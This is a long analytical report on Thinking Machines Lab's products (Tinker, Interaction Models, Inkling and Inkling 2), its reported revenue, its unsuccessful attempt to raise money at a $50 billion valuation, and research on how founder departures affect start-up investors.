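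This is a real market, but in January 2026 it was hard to see how it could support a $50 billion valuation. In 2023, Databricks paid $1.3 billion for MosaicML, which sold tools for training models. Murati wanted a valuation 38 times as high. Contrary Research also cites a figure showing that businesses were spending $8.4 billion on access to language models by mid-2025, when open-source models handled only 13% of the work. If spending was split the same way, open models brought in about $1.1 billion in total, and fine-tuning was only part of that.

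Tinker's prices are also low. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the November 2026 rate for training one of the company's own models as $1.50 per million tokens, or word fragments. A customer who trains on 100 million tokens pays $150. At that rate, Thinking Machines would have to process about 67 trillion tokens a year to earn $100 million from training, roughly one and a half times as many as it used to build its first large model. This somewhat overstates the usage needed, because customers also pay for the text their models generate, and longer inputs cost twice as much to train on. But it gives a rough idea of how much use a $50 billion company would need if Tinker were its only product.

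Investors were presumably paying for future models as well as for Tinker, so the criticism about strategy was especially damaging because it concerned models they couldn't yet see.

### What the company had planned by January

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the frustration over product direction had been resolved, but the researcher was speaking second-hand. The two reporters noted that Thinking Machines had given no hint of when it would release a widely available model or start making money. The Information reported in January that the company was planning a voice assistant and its own models for 2026.

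Murati had also described the company's general direction in public when she launched it in February 2025. According to Contrary Research, her three priorities were helping people adapt AI to their needs, building strong foundations for more capable models, and open science. Tinker closely fits the first. A longer company statement published in July 2026, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, commits the company to training strong models, building tools for customising them, developing better interfaces and publishing research. Apart from the interfaces, these are much the same priorities Murati listed 17 months earlier.

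The company therefore did have a plan. Critics could fairly reply that the plan listed models, tools, interfaces and research, which cover most of what an AI company can do, so it would not have settled what to build first. It also had no dates or revenue targets. In January, Thinking Machines had a direction and one finished product, and its staff may well have disagreed about the order in which to build everything else.

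Heath's remark about the foundation model is harder to judge. The company released its first one, Inkling, only six months later, so it is tempting to conclude that Heath was wrong. But a run of that size can be fairly short. Training takes about six calculations for each token and each parameter in use:

6 × 41 billion parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

A cluster of 4,000 of the Nvidia chips that Thinking Machines used, working at 30% of their top speed, would need about six weeks for the main training run. The size of the cluster is a guess, but the run could easily have started after January. The later stages of training did, because they used data from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released at the end of January. Preparing such a run usually takes much longer than six weeks, and some of Inkling's training settings drew on research that the company had published in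 2025. Heath may have been right that no large run was under way, but the company may already have been preparing for one.

### Interaction models

Thinking Machines previewed the first models of its own on 11 May 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes a system, trained from scratch, that takes in sound, video and text continuously. It alternates between taking in input and producing output every 200 milliseconds, so it can interrupt or translate while someone is still talking, whereas most voice assistants wait for the user to finish. A second, slower model does the harder reasoning in the background.

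The system was quick and good at conversation, but worse at reasoning than its best rival. Its scores appear in *Native Interaction Models*, a technical review by jianyuh (2026). It responded 0.40 seconds after a speaker finished, compared with 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0. On FD-bench v1.5, which tests how well a system handles the flow of conversation, it scored 77.8 to OpenAI's 46.8. On Audio MultiChallenge, which is closer to a test of intelligence, it scored 43.4%, behind OpenAI's 48.5% but ahead of the 36.1% for Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live. The comparison slightly favors Thinking Machines, since OpenAI's 46.8 came from its model's lowest reasoning setting and its 48.5% from a much higher one. Thinking Machines also introduced its own tests, on which ordinary voice systems mostly scored near zero.

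Software engineer Sean Goedecke was not very impressed, pointing out that systems that listen and speak at the same time already existed, including Moshi and PersonaPlex, and that Thinking Machines had itself cited them. In his reading, the company was offering better real-time conversation, a much smaller ambition than building a frontier model.

The preview had no price, and the company planned a wider release for later in the year. Investors could take the preview as evidence that the team could train an unusual model from scratch within a few months of losing its chief technology officer, but they could learn very little from it about future income.

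### Inkling

Inkling, released on 15 July 2026, was the foundation model that critics had said the company lacked. It accepts text, images and sound. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token, a mixture-of-experts design that makes a large model cheaper to run. Anyone can download it under a permissive licence.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The table gives some of the scores the company published at the release.

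| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, open) | GLM 5.2 (Chinese, open) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6% | 70.7% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (computer tasks by typed command) | 63.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
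| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 43.9% | 32.4% | 38.1% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

Inkling did better than Nvidia's model on most of these tests and was well behind the best closed models on all but the last. In independent testing, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 on an index that combines many tests, three points above Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous American leader. It also found that Inkling used about 25,000 tokens per task, against 43,000 for GLM 5.2, which matters to customers who pay by the token. One weakness was Inkling's hallucination rate of 63%.

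The strongest competition came from China. The Decoder noted that GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 offered similar or better performance on text and code at a slightly lower price per token, though Inkling's lower token use may offset some of that difference. Ghaffary suggests Inkling could also appeal to customers because some American businesses were turning to free Chinese models, which raised national concerns, while Meta had moved towards closed models. A good American open model could win customers without being the best in the world. That argument is a little awkward for Thinking Machines because it used Chinese-generated data to start Inkling's later training, though the company says this accounted for a small fraction of the computing.

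Ghaffary reported that Thinking Machines gives Inkling away and aims to make money by charging customers who fine-tune or run it on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described this as focusing on customisation rather than competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on test scores, and reported that the company was already training more powerful successors.

Controlling both the model, Inkling, and the training service, Tinker, is a recognisable product strategy, and it makes Tinker look more sensible than it did in January. Thinking Machines can design each to suit the other. The strategy's weakness is that Inkling's weights are free, so customers can take the model to another provider. Together AI, Fireworks, Databricks and others offered it from the first day, and Thinking Machines has to compete with them on price for customers who only want to run the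 model. It has more of an advantage in training.

### Inkling 2 Small

On 5 November 2026, while again trying to raise money, the company released Inkling 2 Small, the first model of its second generation. The model has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 31, which looks like a sharp fall from Inkling's 41.

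The score appears to have fallen only because Artificial Analysis had made its index much harder in the meantime. Inkling Small, the smaller version of the first model, scored 40 at its release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). It now scores between 10 and 13, depending on how long it reasons, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*, and the median for large open models is 23. On the current scale, Inkling 2 Small scores more than twice as high as its predecessor and well above the median for its class.

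It was also competitive at programming, at least in the company's own comparison. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it solved 72.1% of the tasks, more than the Chinese models Kimi K3 (68.5%) and GLM-5.3-Flash (63.4%) but fewer than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (77.0%). The DeepSeek model did better on four of the five coding and research tests for which both have scores. On a separate test of writing fast code for graphics chips, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 tasks out of 69, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Thinking Machines had moved up among open models but had not caught the leaders. *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives it a 6% chance of having a top-ten model before 2028.

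The company changed its approach to the release slightly, at first offering Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, with the free download to follow a week later, after outside safety testing. The delay also gave Tinker a short period without competition. Sacra, which researches private companies, cites measurements showing that the new model uses about 150,000 tokens and costs $1.18 per task, up from 37,000 tokens and $0.20 for Inkling Small. Using more tokens brings in more money per task, but it also requires more chips, and some customers will prefer a cheaper model.

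Two weeks later the company added Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that can run on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it solved 48.2% of DeepSWE, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The company earns nothing from a model on a customer's laptop unless the customer also pays to fine-tune it.

### Revenue

Contrary Research still described Thinking Machines as "pre-revenue" in early 2026. *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company's annual revenue run rate had passed $100 million by September, citing TechCrunch, which attributed the figure to a source with knowledge of the company's finances. A run rate projects recent revenue, often a single month's, over a full year, so the company had not necessarily earned $100 million.

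A reporter at The Information put the figure higher, in the "hundreds of millions", according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026). This is consistent with the lower claim of more than $100 million. Both figures came out while the company was looking for investors, who would welcome a large number, and nobody outside the company has audited them, so the lower claim is safer to use. In *What will Thinking Machines Lab's annualized revenue run rate be*, FutureSearch estimates between $125 million and $175 million for autumn 2026, but it relies on the same press reports and adds no new evidence.

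Even $100 million is a lot for a service that had opened to all customers only in December 2025. It also weakens the part of the criticism about the lack of a clear business strategy. The service was already on sale when Heath's sources made that criticism, and Thinking Machines still makes money in essentially the same way.

The income may be less steady than a run rate implies. Tinker charges for use, and a customer who has finished training a model may not need to train another for months. The company also spends part of every payment on chips, and it has not published its margins. FutureSearch nevertheless thinks Thinking Machines behaves more like a business than any other new lab hoping to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. FutureSearch's median forecast for the run rate at the end of 2027 is $360 million. A $50 billion valuation would be about 139 times that annual revenue.

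## The attempt to raise money at a $50 billion valuation

On 13 November 2025, about a month after Tinker came out, Bloomberg reported that Thinking Machines was already in early talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. The terms were not final, according to the opening of Bloomberg's story, which OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value* reproduces. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought the figure could rise to $55 billion or $60 billion, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025). The Information also reported the talks on the afternoon of 13 November.

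Four days later, The Information added that Murati hoped to raise up to $5 billion, which would have brought the total to $7 billion with the seed money. She wanted the money for research, hiring and computing power, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. WIRED gave the amount as more than $4 billion.

Investors in early talks usually haven't committed to anything. Murati wanted a $50 billion valuation, and there is no evidence that any investor agreed to it.

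### What $50 billion would have meant

It is unclear whether the $50 billion included the new money. Bloomberg and Reuters compared it with the $12 billion post-money valuation from the July seed round. The Information and Sources compared it with the same round's pre-money valuation of $10 billion. Murati may have given investors a round number, and each outlet may have compared it with the seed figure it normally used.

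Bloomberg specified in June 2025 that the seed valuation was "before the investment", but the opening of its November story had no such wording. This slightly suggests that the $50 billion valuation was post-money, though that may never have been settled, since nobody signed anything.

The difference has a modest effect on how much of the company $4 billion would have bought:

If $50 billion was pre-money: $4 billion ÷ ($50 billion + $4 billion) = 7.4%

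If $50 billion was post-money: $4 billion ÷ $50 billion = 8.0%

An investment of $5 billion would have bought 9.1% of the company if the $50 billion valuation excluded the new money, or 10% if it included it. Either way, Murati was offering new investors about half the stake that the seed investors got, for at least twice the money.

The choice also changes how large the rise over the seed round looks. The table assumes an investment of $4 billion.

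| | $50 billion is pre-money | $50 billion is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $50 billion | $46 billion |
| Value after the investment | $54 billion | $50 billion |
| Rise in pre-money value (seed: $10 billion) | 5.0 times | 4.6 times |
| Rise in post-money value (seed: $12 billion) | 4.5 times | 4.2 times |
| Rise in the price of a share | 4.2 times | 3.8 times |

The last row mattered most to existing shareholders. It is the new pre-money value divided by the old post-money value, which are both valuations of the same set of shares. A $50 million seed investment would have been worth about $208 million or $192 million, and the whole $2 billion seed investment would have been worth $8.3 billion or $7.7 billion on paper. The true figures would have been a little lower if the company had issued more shares to staff in the meantime.

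The Decoder wrongly described $50 billion as "more than five times" the previous round. It is exactly five times the $10 billion pre-money valuation and 4.2 times the $12 billion post-money valuation. The phrase would be accurate only if the new valuation had reached the $55 billion or $60 billion that some of Bloomberg's sources mentioned and were compared with the pre-money figure.

### What investors said in January

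Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that "several" of the company's existing investors had told her on the night of 14 January that the departures caught them off guard. She did not name the investors, and added that she couldn't imagine the news gave them much confidence, though this was her own opinion.

The Information's longer article, which Palazzolo wrote with Erin Woo, reported that some of the company's investors were "rattled". According to The Decoder, the article gave no specifics. Palazzolo worked on both reports, so they may well describe the same investors and shouldn't count as separate evidence. "Several" is also a small part of a group that could have had up to 40 members.

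No existing or prospective investor has reacted negatively on the record. The closest thing to such a reaction is a joke by Siegler, in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, that investors might want half off now that half the co-founders had gone. But he had left GV before it invested, and he wrote that he had no inside knowledge.

The backers' surprise suggests that Murati had not prepared them for the loss of her chief technology officer, even though, if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, she had been worried about his work for months. It doesn't show that they wanted to get out. Some of them had probably discussed the new round with her, since a founder normally asks existing investors first, and they would have had good reason to wonder what else she hadn't mentioned.

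The reactions of prospective investors mattered more to the fundraising, but almost nothing is known about them. The Information's headline, *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, doesn't indicate how these investors reacted. The Decoder's warning that the round "could be in jeopardy" was a reasonable guess.

Investors' later actions are better evidence than these anonymous remarks. By September 2026, two seed investors, Accel and Nvidia, were in talks to invest more, according to The Next Web, so any worries they had in January had not ended their interest in the company.

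### Whether the departures caused the trouble

People close to the company told Heath that it had been struggling to raise money "over the last couple of months". Two months before 15 January was mid-November, when Bloomberg was still describing the talks as early. Either the trouble began almost as soon as the talks did, or the sources were imprecise about the timing.

A deal of this size can take more than two months. Murati was talking to seed investors by October 2024 and did not announce that round until July 2025. Still, insiders can often tell a slow negotiation from a failing one, and the New York Times story that Infinity Compliance reposted also describes the company as struggling to raise money by the 12 January meeting.

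Both accounts came out after the three men had left, so some of the sources may have been reading the problem back into the autumn. But if they are right, the January departures cannot be the only reason the fundraising failed. The order of events was roughly this:

| Date | Staff | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tulloch leaves for Meta; Zoph starts talking to Altman | |
| 13–17 November 2025 | | News reports of talks at $50 billion, for up to $5 billion |
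| Mid-November to mid-January | OpenAI recruits Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz over "several weeks" | Murati struggles to raise the money, according to Heath's sources |
| 14 January 2026 | Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz leave | |
| September 2026 | Four of the six co-founders have gone | News reports of new talks at about $40 billion |

The weak fundraising may have led people to leave. The Times mentions it while explaining why Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were unhappy. It may also be why they urged Murati to strike a deal with another company, since shareholders tend to look for a buyer when new money isn't arriving. As a higher share price became less likely, their shares also gave them less reason to stay.

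This explanation doesn't fit the dates well in Zoph's case. His talks with Altman began in October, before the fundraising became public and, by Heath's timeline, before it ran into difficulty. Tulloch had also left by then. The explanation fits Metz and Schoenholz better, because Simo's "several weeks" puts the start of OpenAI's recruiting at about December.

The opposite explanation is that the departures caused the fundraising to fail. The Next Web's September article describes them as "part of why the $50bn attempt failed", but it cites no investor who withdrew for that reason. They could have done damage, because an investor who had spent December studying the company would have been assessing a team that included Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, and would have had to start again in January. Tulloch's move may have hurt too, and it came early enough to affect the talks from the beginning.

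A third possibility is that doubts about strategy caused the trouble with both staff and investors. Heath's sources complained about the fundraising and the lack of a clear strategy together, and WIRED's source linked the staff changes to the long argument over what to build. This would explain why the first signs of both problems date from the autumn. The funds that had turned down the seed round because the company had no product plan also had more reason to object at five times the price.

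Only the staff's doubts are documented, which weakens this explanation. Nobody who declined to invest at a $50 billion valuation has explained why, even anonymously.

Later events suggest that concerns about strategy hindered the fundraising more than the departures did. By September 2026 the company had lost another co-founder and several more of its founding team, yet investors were discussing a valuation of about $40 billion. If the departures had been the main obstacle, raising money should have become harder as more people left. Meanwhile, the business had improved, and it now had its own foundation model and a reported run rate of more than $100 million.

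This comparison is an imperfect test. Nvidia was expected to supply about half the money in September, and it has its own reason to invest, since Thinking Machines buys Nvidia's chips. Investors' general enthusiasm for AI may also have changed over those months.

Another, simpler explanation is that $50 billion was too much. Siegler called the fundraising efforts "seemingly outlandish". He also pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion without any product. Some investors were clearly willing to pay a lot for a famous researcher and a plan. But Murati wanted a valuation 56% higher than Safe Superintelligence's, for a company with one product and hardly any revenue. An investor could have liked the team and the strategy and still refused to invest at that price.

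Murati's power over the board may have made the price harder to accept. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas had reported the arrangement months earlier in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, so new investors knew to ask about it. They would have been paying about four times as much per share as the seed investors without necessarily getting any more say in how the company was run. It is not known whether anyone objected.

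Most likely, Murati sought too high a valuation for a company that couldn't yet show what would follow Tinker, and the departures then badly damaged fundraising that was already in trouble. The slow fundraising probably also made OpenAI's offers more tempting, at least to Metz and Schoenholz.

### Selling the company instead

Murati could also have sold the company or merged it with a larger one, as Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had urged. At least two large companies, Meta and Apple, had shown some interest in 2025. Meta's approach is better documented, since both Heath and the Times reported it. Apple met with Murati to discuss a possible acquisition, according to 9to5Mac, which credits Bloomberg's Mark Gurman.

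Reports of contact with Anthropic are vaguer. The Times story describes Murati as having "developed closer ties" with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which could mean merger talks, a commercial partnership or just more frequent conversations between two former OpenAI executives. The same sentence mentions Meta's interest in buying Thinking Machines, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic was also a bidder.

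The Times reports that no deal resulted but does not explain why, and Murati has not given her reasons. Price is one likely obstacle. The Next Web reported that Meta offered roughly $1 billion. If it did so after the seed round closed, the offer would have been only half of what investors had just put in. With an ordinary liquidation preference, they would have taken all of it, leaving nothing for the founders and staff. If Meta made the offer before the seed round, it would still have been only a tenth of the valuation that investors were about to agree to.

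A higher offer would have divided the company's staff and investors. At $12 billion, the seed round's post-money valuation, the seed investors would have got their $2 billion back with no profit, while the founders and staff would have shared about $10 billion. An engineer who had worked there for a year would have done very well, but a venture capital firm that hoped to own part of the next Google would have been disappointed. Murati was telling investors that the company was worth $50 billion, and she could hardly accept $12 billion while she still believed she could raise money at the higher valuation.

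She could also refuse any offer because she controlled the board. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz could try to persuade her but could not force a deal. This may be why, in the account relayed by The Independent, they asked for Zoph to have more power. That was another way to change the company's direction if she would not sell.

Buyers also had less reason to make a deal by then, because Meta and OpenAI were already hiring the researchers individually. Siegler guessed in January that Thinking Machines would either announce new funding soon, to improve the story, or be "hackquired", meaning a larger company would hire its team without formally buying the business. Ten months later, Thinking Machines was still independent.

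### How the talks ended

Thinking Machines Lab was probably still trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation when Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left. On 15 January, Heath wrote that Murati "has been aiming" for that valuation, and The Decoder's article on the departures described the company as still pursuing it. The attempt had ended by 3 September, when The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment.

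The talks therefore ended at some point in a period of nearly eight months, most likely near the beginning. In March, Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount as part of an agreement to supply chips. If a round at $50 billion had still been within reach, Murati would have had good reason to announce it at the same time, to counter two months of bad press. No valuation was announced, which suggests that the talks had lapsed by then, though they could have continued privately for longer.

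The Next Web, however, writes that other investors "walked away" from the price ten months before September, which would be November 2025. That is too early to fit the January reports. The talks became public in November, so the article was probably counting from the first news of them.

Secondary reports also make the ending sound more dramatic than the evidence supports. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a Chinese news brief produced automatically by an AI model, reports that the talks broke down, and Park writes of a "repricing" from a failed round at $50 billion to $60 billion. But no investor is known to have agreed to an earlier price that could be revised, and no public record shows either side rejecting or withdrawing a formal offer. The evidence supports only The Next Web's plainer wording, that the talks "did not close".

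The size of the later discount depends on whether the $50 billion included the new investment. The Next Web calculates that the new valuation was at least 20% below what Murati had wanted, which is correct for a valuation of exactly $40 billion if both figures are pre-money. If the $50 billion had included $4 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation would have been $46 billion and the discount would be 13%.

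## How much founders matter to investors

Venture capitalists generally dislike seeing founders leave, as Kahn and Goldman noted in their article on the Thinking Machines departures. Economists have studied whether that dislike makes sense, and the answer seems to depend on why the founder left and how much the company had already built that would remain without the founder.

### What draws investors to a start-up

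*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The investors rated the management team as more important than the product or technology, both in choosing what to fund and in explaining why investments succeeded or failed.

Surveys only record what investors say they do. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested their behaviour with an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with individual investors. AngelList regularly emailed investors about promising start-ups. Each email described the start-up's idea and listed up to three strengths: the founders' backgrounds, the company's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and its current investors. AngelList included a strength only if it was impressive enough, for example if a founder had worked at Google.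 In the summer of 2013 the researchers left out some of these strengths at random, so investors received different emails about the same company. They sent 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups to 4,494 investors and recorded who clicked to see the full profile.

Investors opened about half the emails and clicked on 16.5% of those they opened. Including information about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Information about traction and current investors had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. Investors who had never backed a company responded to all three kinds of information, while experienced ones responded only to information about the team.

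Bernstein and colleagues think investors value founders partly for their ability to carry out the idea. A strong team might also attract investors because talented people with other options have chosen to work on the idea, which suggests the idea is good. If that were the only reason, investors with expertise in the start-up's industry should care less about the team, since they can judge the idea themselves, but they cared just as much. By this reasoning, Thinking Machines lost in January both skilled people and the reassurance that well-informed insiders wanted to be there.

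A click is only an early step toward an investment. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that the study looked at the first stage of filtering, and that an investor might narrow 1,000 business plans a year to 50 meetings and then to two investments.

Investors may also rely on the team too much. In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) used the records of one early-stage venture capital firm, which had looked at more than 8,000 deals and scored some of them on team, market, product and exit prospects. The team score best predicted whether a start-up would raise at least $1 million, but it did not explain larger fundraising or long-term success, which the market and product scores predicted better. These results come from one firm and may not apply generally. If they hold for AI companies, a famous team would have helped Murati much more with her seed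 round than with the next one.

### Whether successful companies keep their founders

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock market listing and for about three years afterward. Only one changed its main line of business, but managers changed far more often. At the listing, 72% of the chief executives had already held the job when the company wrote its business plan. About three years later, 44% had. The researchers concluded that investors should put somewhat more weight on the business (the horse) and less on the managers (the jockey).

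However, every company in the sample succeeded. If 100 start-ups lost a founder, 90 closed and ten reached the stock market, a study of listed companies would include only the ten, and founders would look easy to replace. Kaplan and colleagues repeated part of the work with the non-financial start-ups that listed in 2004, and found that 7.5% had changed their line of business. This makes it less likely that the original 50 were unusual, but the 2004 sample also leaves out start-ups that closed before listing.

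They also found that companies with more assets separable from their people, such as patents, at the time of the business plan went on to replace more of their managers. Founders seem to matter less once a company owns something that keeps its value when they leave. In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan said that investors should back the business "except—perhaps—for raw start-ups".

In January 2026 Thinking Machines had Tinker, some published research and whatever remained of its $2 billion, but most of what investors hoped for still depended on its staff's knowledge and ideas. By the time Weng left in July, the company had also released Inkling, so her departure should have worried investors less than the January ones, even though she was also a co-founder.

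### What happens after a founder leaves

Simply comparing companies that keep their founders with companies that lose them is misleading, because founders are more likely to leave a company already in trouble. Ewens and Marx (2017) tried to get around this in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, a study of 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% of the companies replaced at least one founder, and in the raw figures, the ones that did were less likely to go public or be sold.

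Ewens and Marx then studied fourteen American states that had made non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival, easier or harder to enforce. Stricter enforcement left fewer experienced executives free to take over a start-up, so founders were more likely to keep their jobs. The law changes presumably had nothing to do with how well any particular start-up was doing, which helped separate the effect of replacing a founder from the trouble that often comes first. The result then reversed, and replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely, especially when the founder held a senior post and then left the company.

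This is the most encouraging finding for Thinking Machines' investors, since Murati replaced her chief technology officer with a well-known engineer on the day she fired him. One caveat is that looser non-compete laws also make it easier for other staff to leave a start-up, which could separately affect its performance. The study is also about founders whom somebody chose to replace, and nobody at Thinking Machines is known to have wanted Metz or Schoenholz to go.

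Research on unwanted departures is much less comforting. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied start-ups after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. A death has little to do with how promising the business was, so it is a fairly clean test of how much the entrepreneur mattered. Growth and profitability fell and stayed down. The main effect on small start-ups was a lower chance of survival, while sales at larger ones fell by about 60% on average.

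*Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) covers the situation most similar to the one in January. Wang studied young British companies after a regional policy changed their managers' outside opportunities, and found that losing a senior manager significantly harmed performance and that these managers were difficult to replace. A company that loses staff to a competitor may be even worse off, because the competitor picks the people it most wants.

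*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) reports mixed results among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced a founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster. Investors who own shares in dozens of companies might accept that trade-off, but it is less appealing to someone with $50 million in one of them.

### Why an AI laboratory may be different

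The typical start-up in the AngelList experiment had two founders and three employees and asked for a pre-money valuation of $5 million. Thinking Machines' seed valuation was 2,000 times that. A company with $2 billion can hire replacements that a five-person start-up could not afford, so each departure should do less damage.

Thinking Machines also had more founders than most of the 49 companies whose founders Kaplan and colleagues could identify. Of those companies, 21 had only one founder and just 11 had three or more. Losing one of six co-founders is much less serious than losing the only one, but Thinking Machines lost three of its six in about three months, between October and January, which is harder to compare with either case.

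Other differences make the departures look worse. A researcher who leaves an AI laboratory usually goes to one of a handful of direct competitors, knows how the old employer trains its models, and can recommend former colleagues to the new one. The benefit that Ewens and Marx found also depends partly on investors being able to put in a better manager, and Murati's voting power meant that her investors could not do that without her agreement. The company's plans were also so broad that an investor who wanted to bet on the business (the "horse") would have had trouble saying what it was.

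### Why founders of AI companies leave so readily

Founders used to be known for enduring almost anything before abandoning a company. In August 2026, after Weng left, Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* gave four reasons why AI founders are different.

Many AI founders are researchers who never especially wanted to run a business. Their companies often build such similar things that moving to a rival barely changes the work. Starting an AI company has also become fairly easy, so founders may not have put in the years of effort that would make them want to see it through. Shares are a weak reason to stay when almost every other AI company offers shares that look just as valuable, and founders can sell some of their own early through secondary sales.

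Axios gives no figures for any of this. The similarity between laboratories is the reason that best fits Thinking Machines, since Zoph, Metz and Weng all returned to a company where they had worked before. The ease of starting a company fits worst, because all four departing co-founders joined large companies.

If Axios is broadly right, a founder's departure from an AI company is weaker evidence of trouble there than it would be in another industry. A founder who would leave a healthy company for a slightly better job reveals little about the company by leaving. The company still needs someone to do the founder's work, so investors would be wise to worry just as much about who that will be, but less about what the founder may know of the company's problems.

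In October 2025, Axios suggested that venture capital firms add stricter founder-retention terms to their deals. Instead, founders gained more opportunities to sell shares early. Investors who worry about departures have therefore been helping to make it easier for founders to leave, presumably because founders with several funding offers can refuse those with strict terms.

### Three AI companies that lost founders, or nearly did

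Private companies have no daily share price to track when a founder resigns, so the table compares the nearest available valuations for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Company | Change among founders | Valuation before | Valuation after | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Daniel Gross left in June 2025 | $32 billion (April 2025) | None published | Nvidia's money and chips |
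| OpenAI | Sam Altman was out for five days in November 2023 | About $86 billion (share sale under way) | $80 billion to $86 billion (same sale, early 2024) | Altman's return; ChatGPT; Microsoft |
| xAI | Three of 12 co-founders had left by January 2026 | About $51 billion (by February 2025) | About $230 billion, reportedly (January 2026) | Merger with X; data centres; Musk |

**Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy. Its valuation rose from $5 billion that September (Fortune, 2025) to $32 billion in a $2 billion round the following spring (Inshorts, *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*). Meta then reportedly tried to buy the company, was turned down, and recruited Gross, SSI's chief executive (Neowin, *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition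 rumors*). Sutskever wrote to staff and investors that Gross's time at SSI had "been winding down" (SSI, 2025). Sutskever took over as chief executive, and the technical staff continued to report to him.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced what it called a substantial investment in SSI. A person briefed on the deal told Reuters reporter Seetharaman that it was $5 billion. SSI could still raise money a year after Gross, one of its founders, left, even without a product or revenue. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) gives the valuation as $32 billion, but that figure dates from before he left. Neither company published a new valuation, so the effect of his departure on SSI's value is unknown.

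SSI, like Thinking Machines, was an Nvidia customer when Nvidia invested in it, so Nvidia's money is a weaker sign of confidence than the same amount from an investor that doesn't sell to the company. Semafor makes this point about the SSI deal, and Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described wider unease about such deals. However, Nvidia (2026) says it had rare access to SSI's closely guarded research before it invested, so it presumably liked something it saw.

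Gross's departure was also very different from those at Thinking Machines. SSI lost the person who ran it but kept the scientist who was the main reason investors had backed it. Thinking Machines lost senior researchers, while Murati stayed to run the company.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Employees were preparing to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and the sale went ahead early the next year at a valuation that press reports put at $80 billion or more.

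The nearly unchanged price is almost no evidence of what OpenAI would have been worth without Altman, because he was back by the time investors bought their shares. The letter is more informative because it suggests that OpenAI could have lost most of its staff if he had been removed permanently, although employees who expected to sell shares also had a financial reason to want him back.

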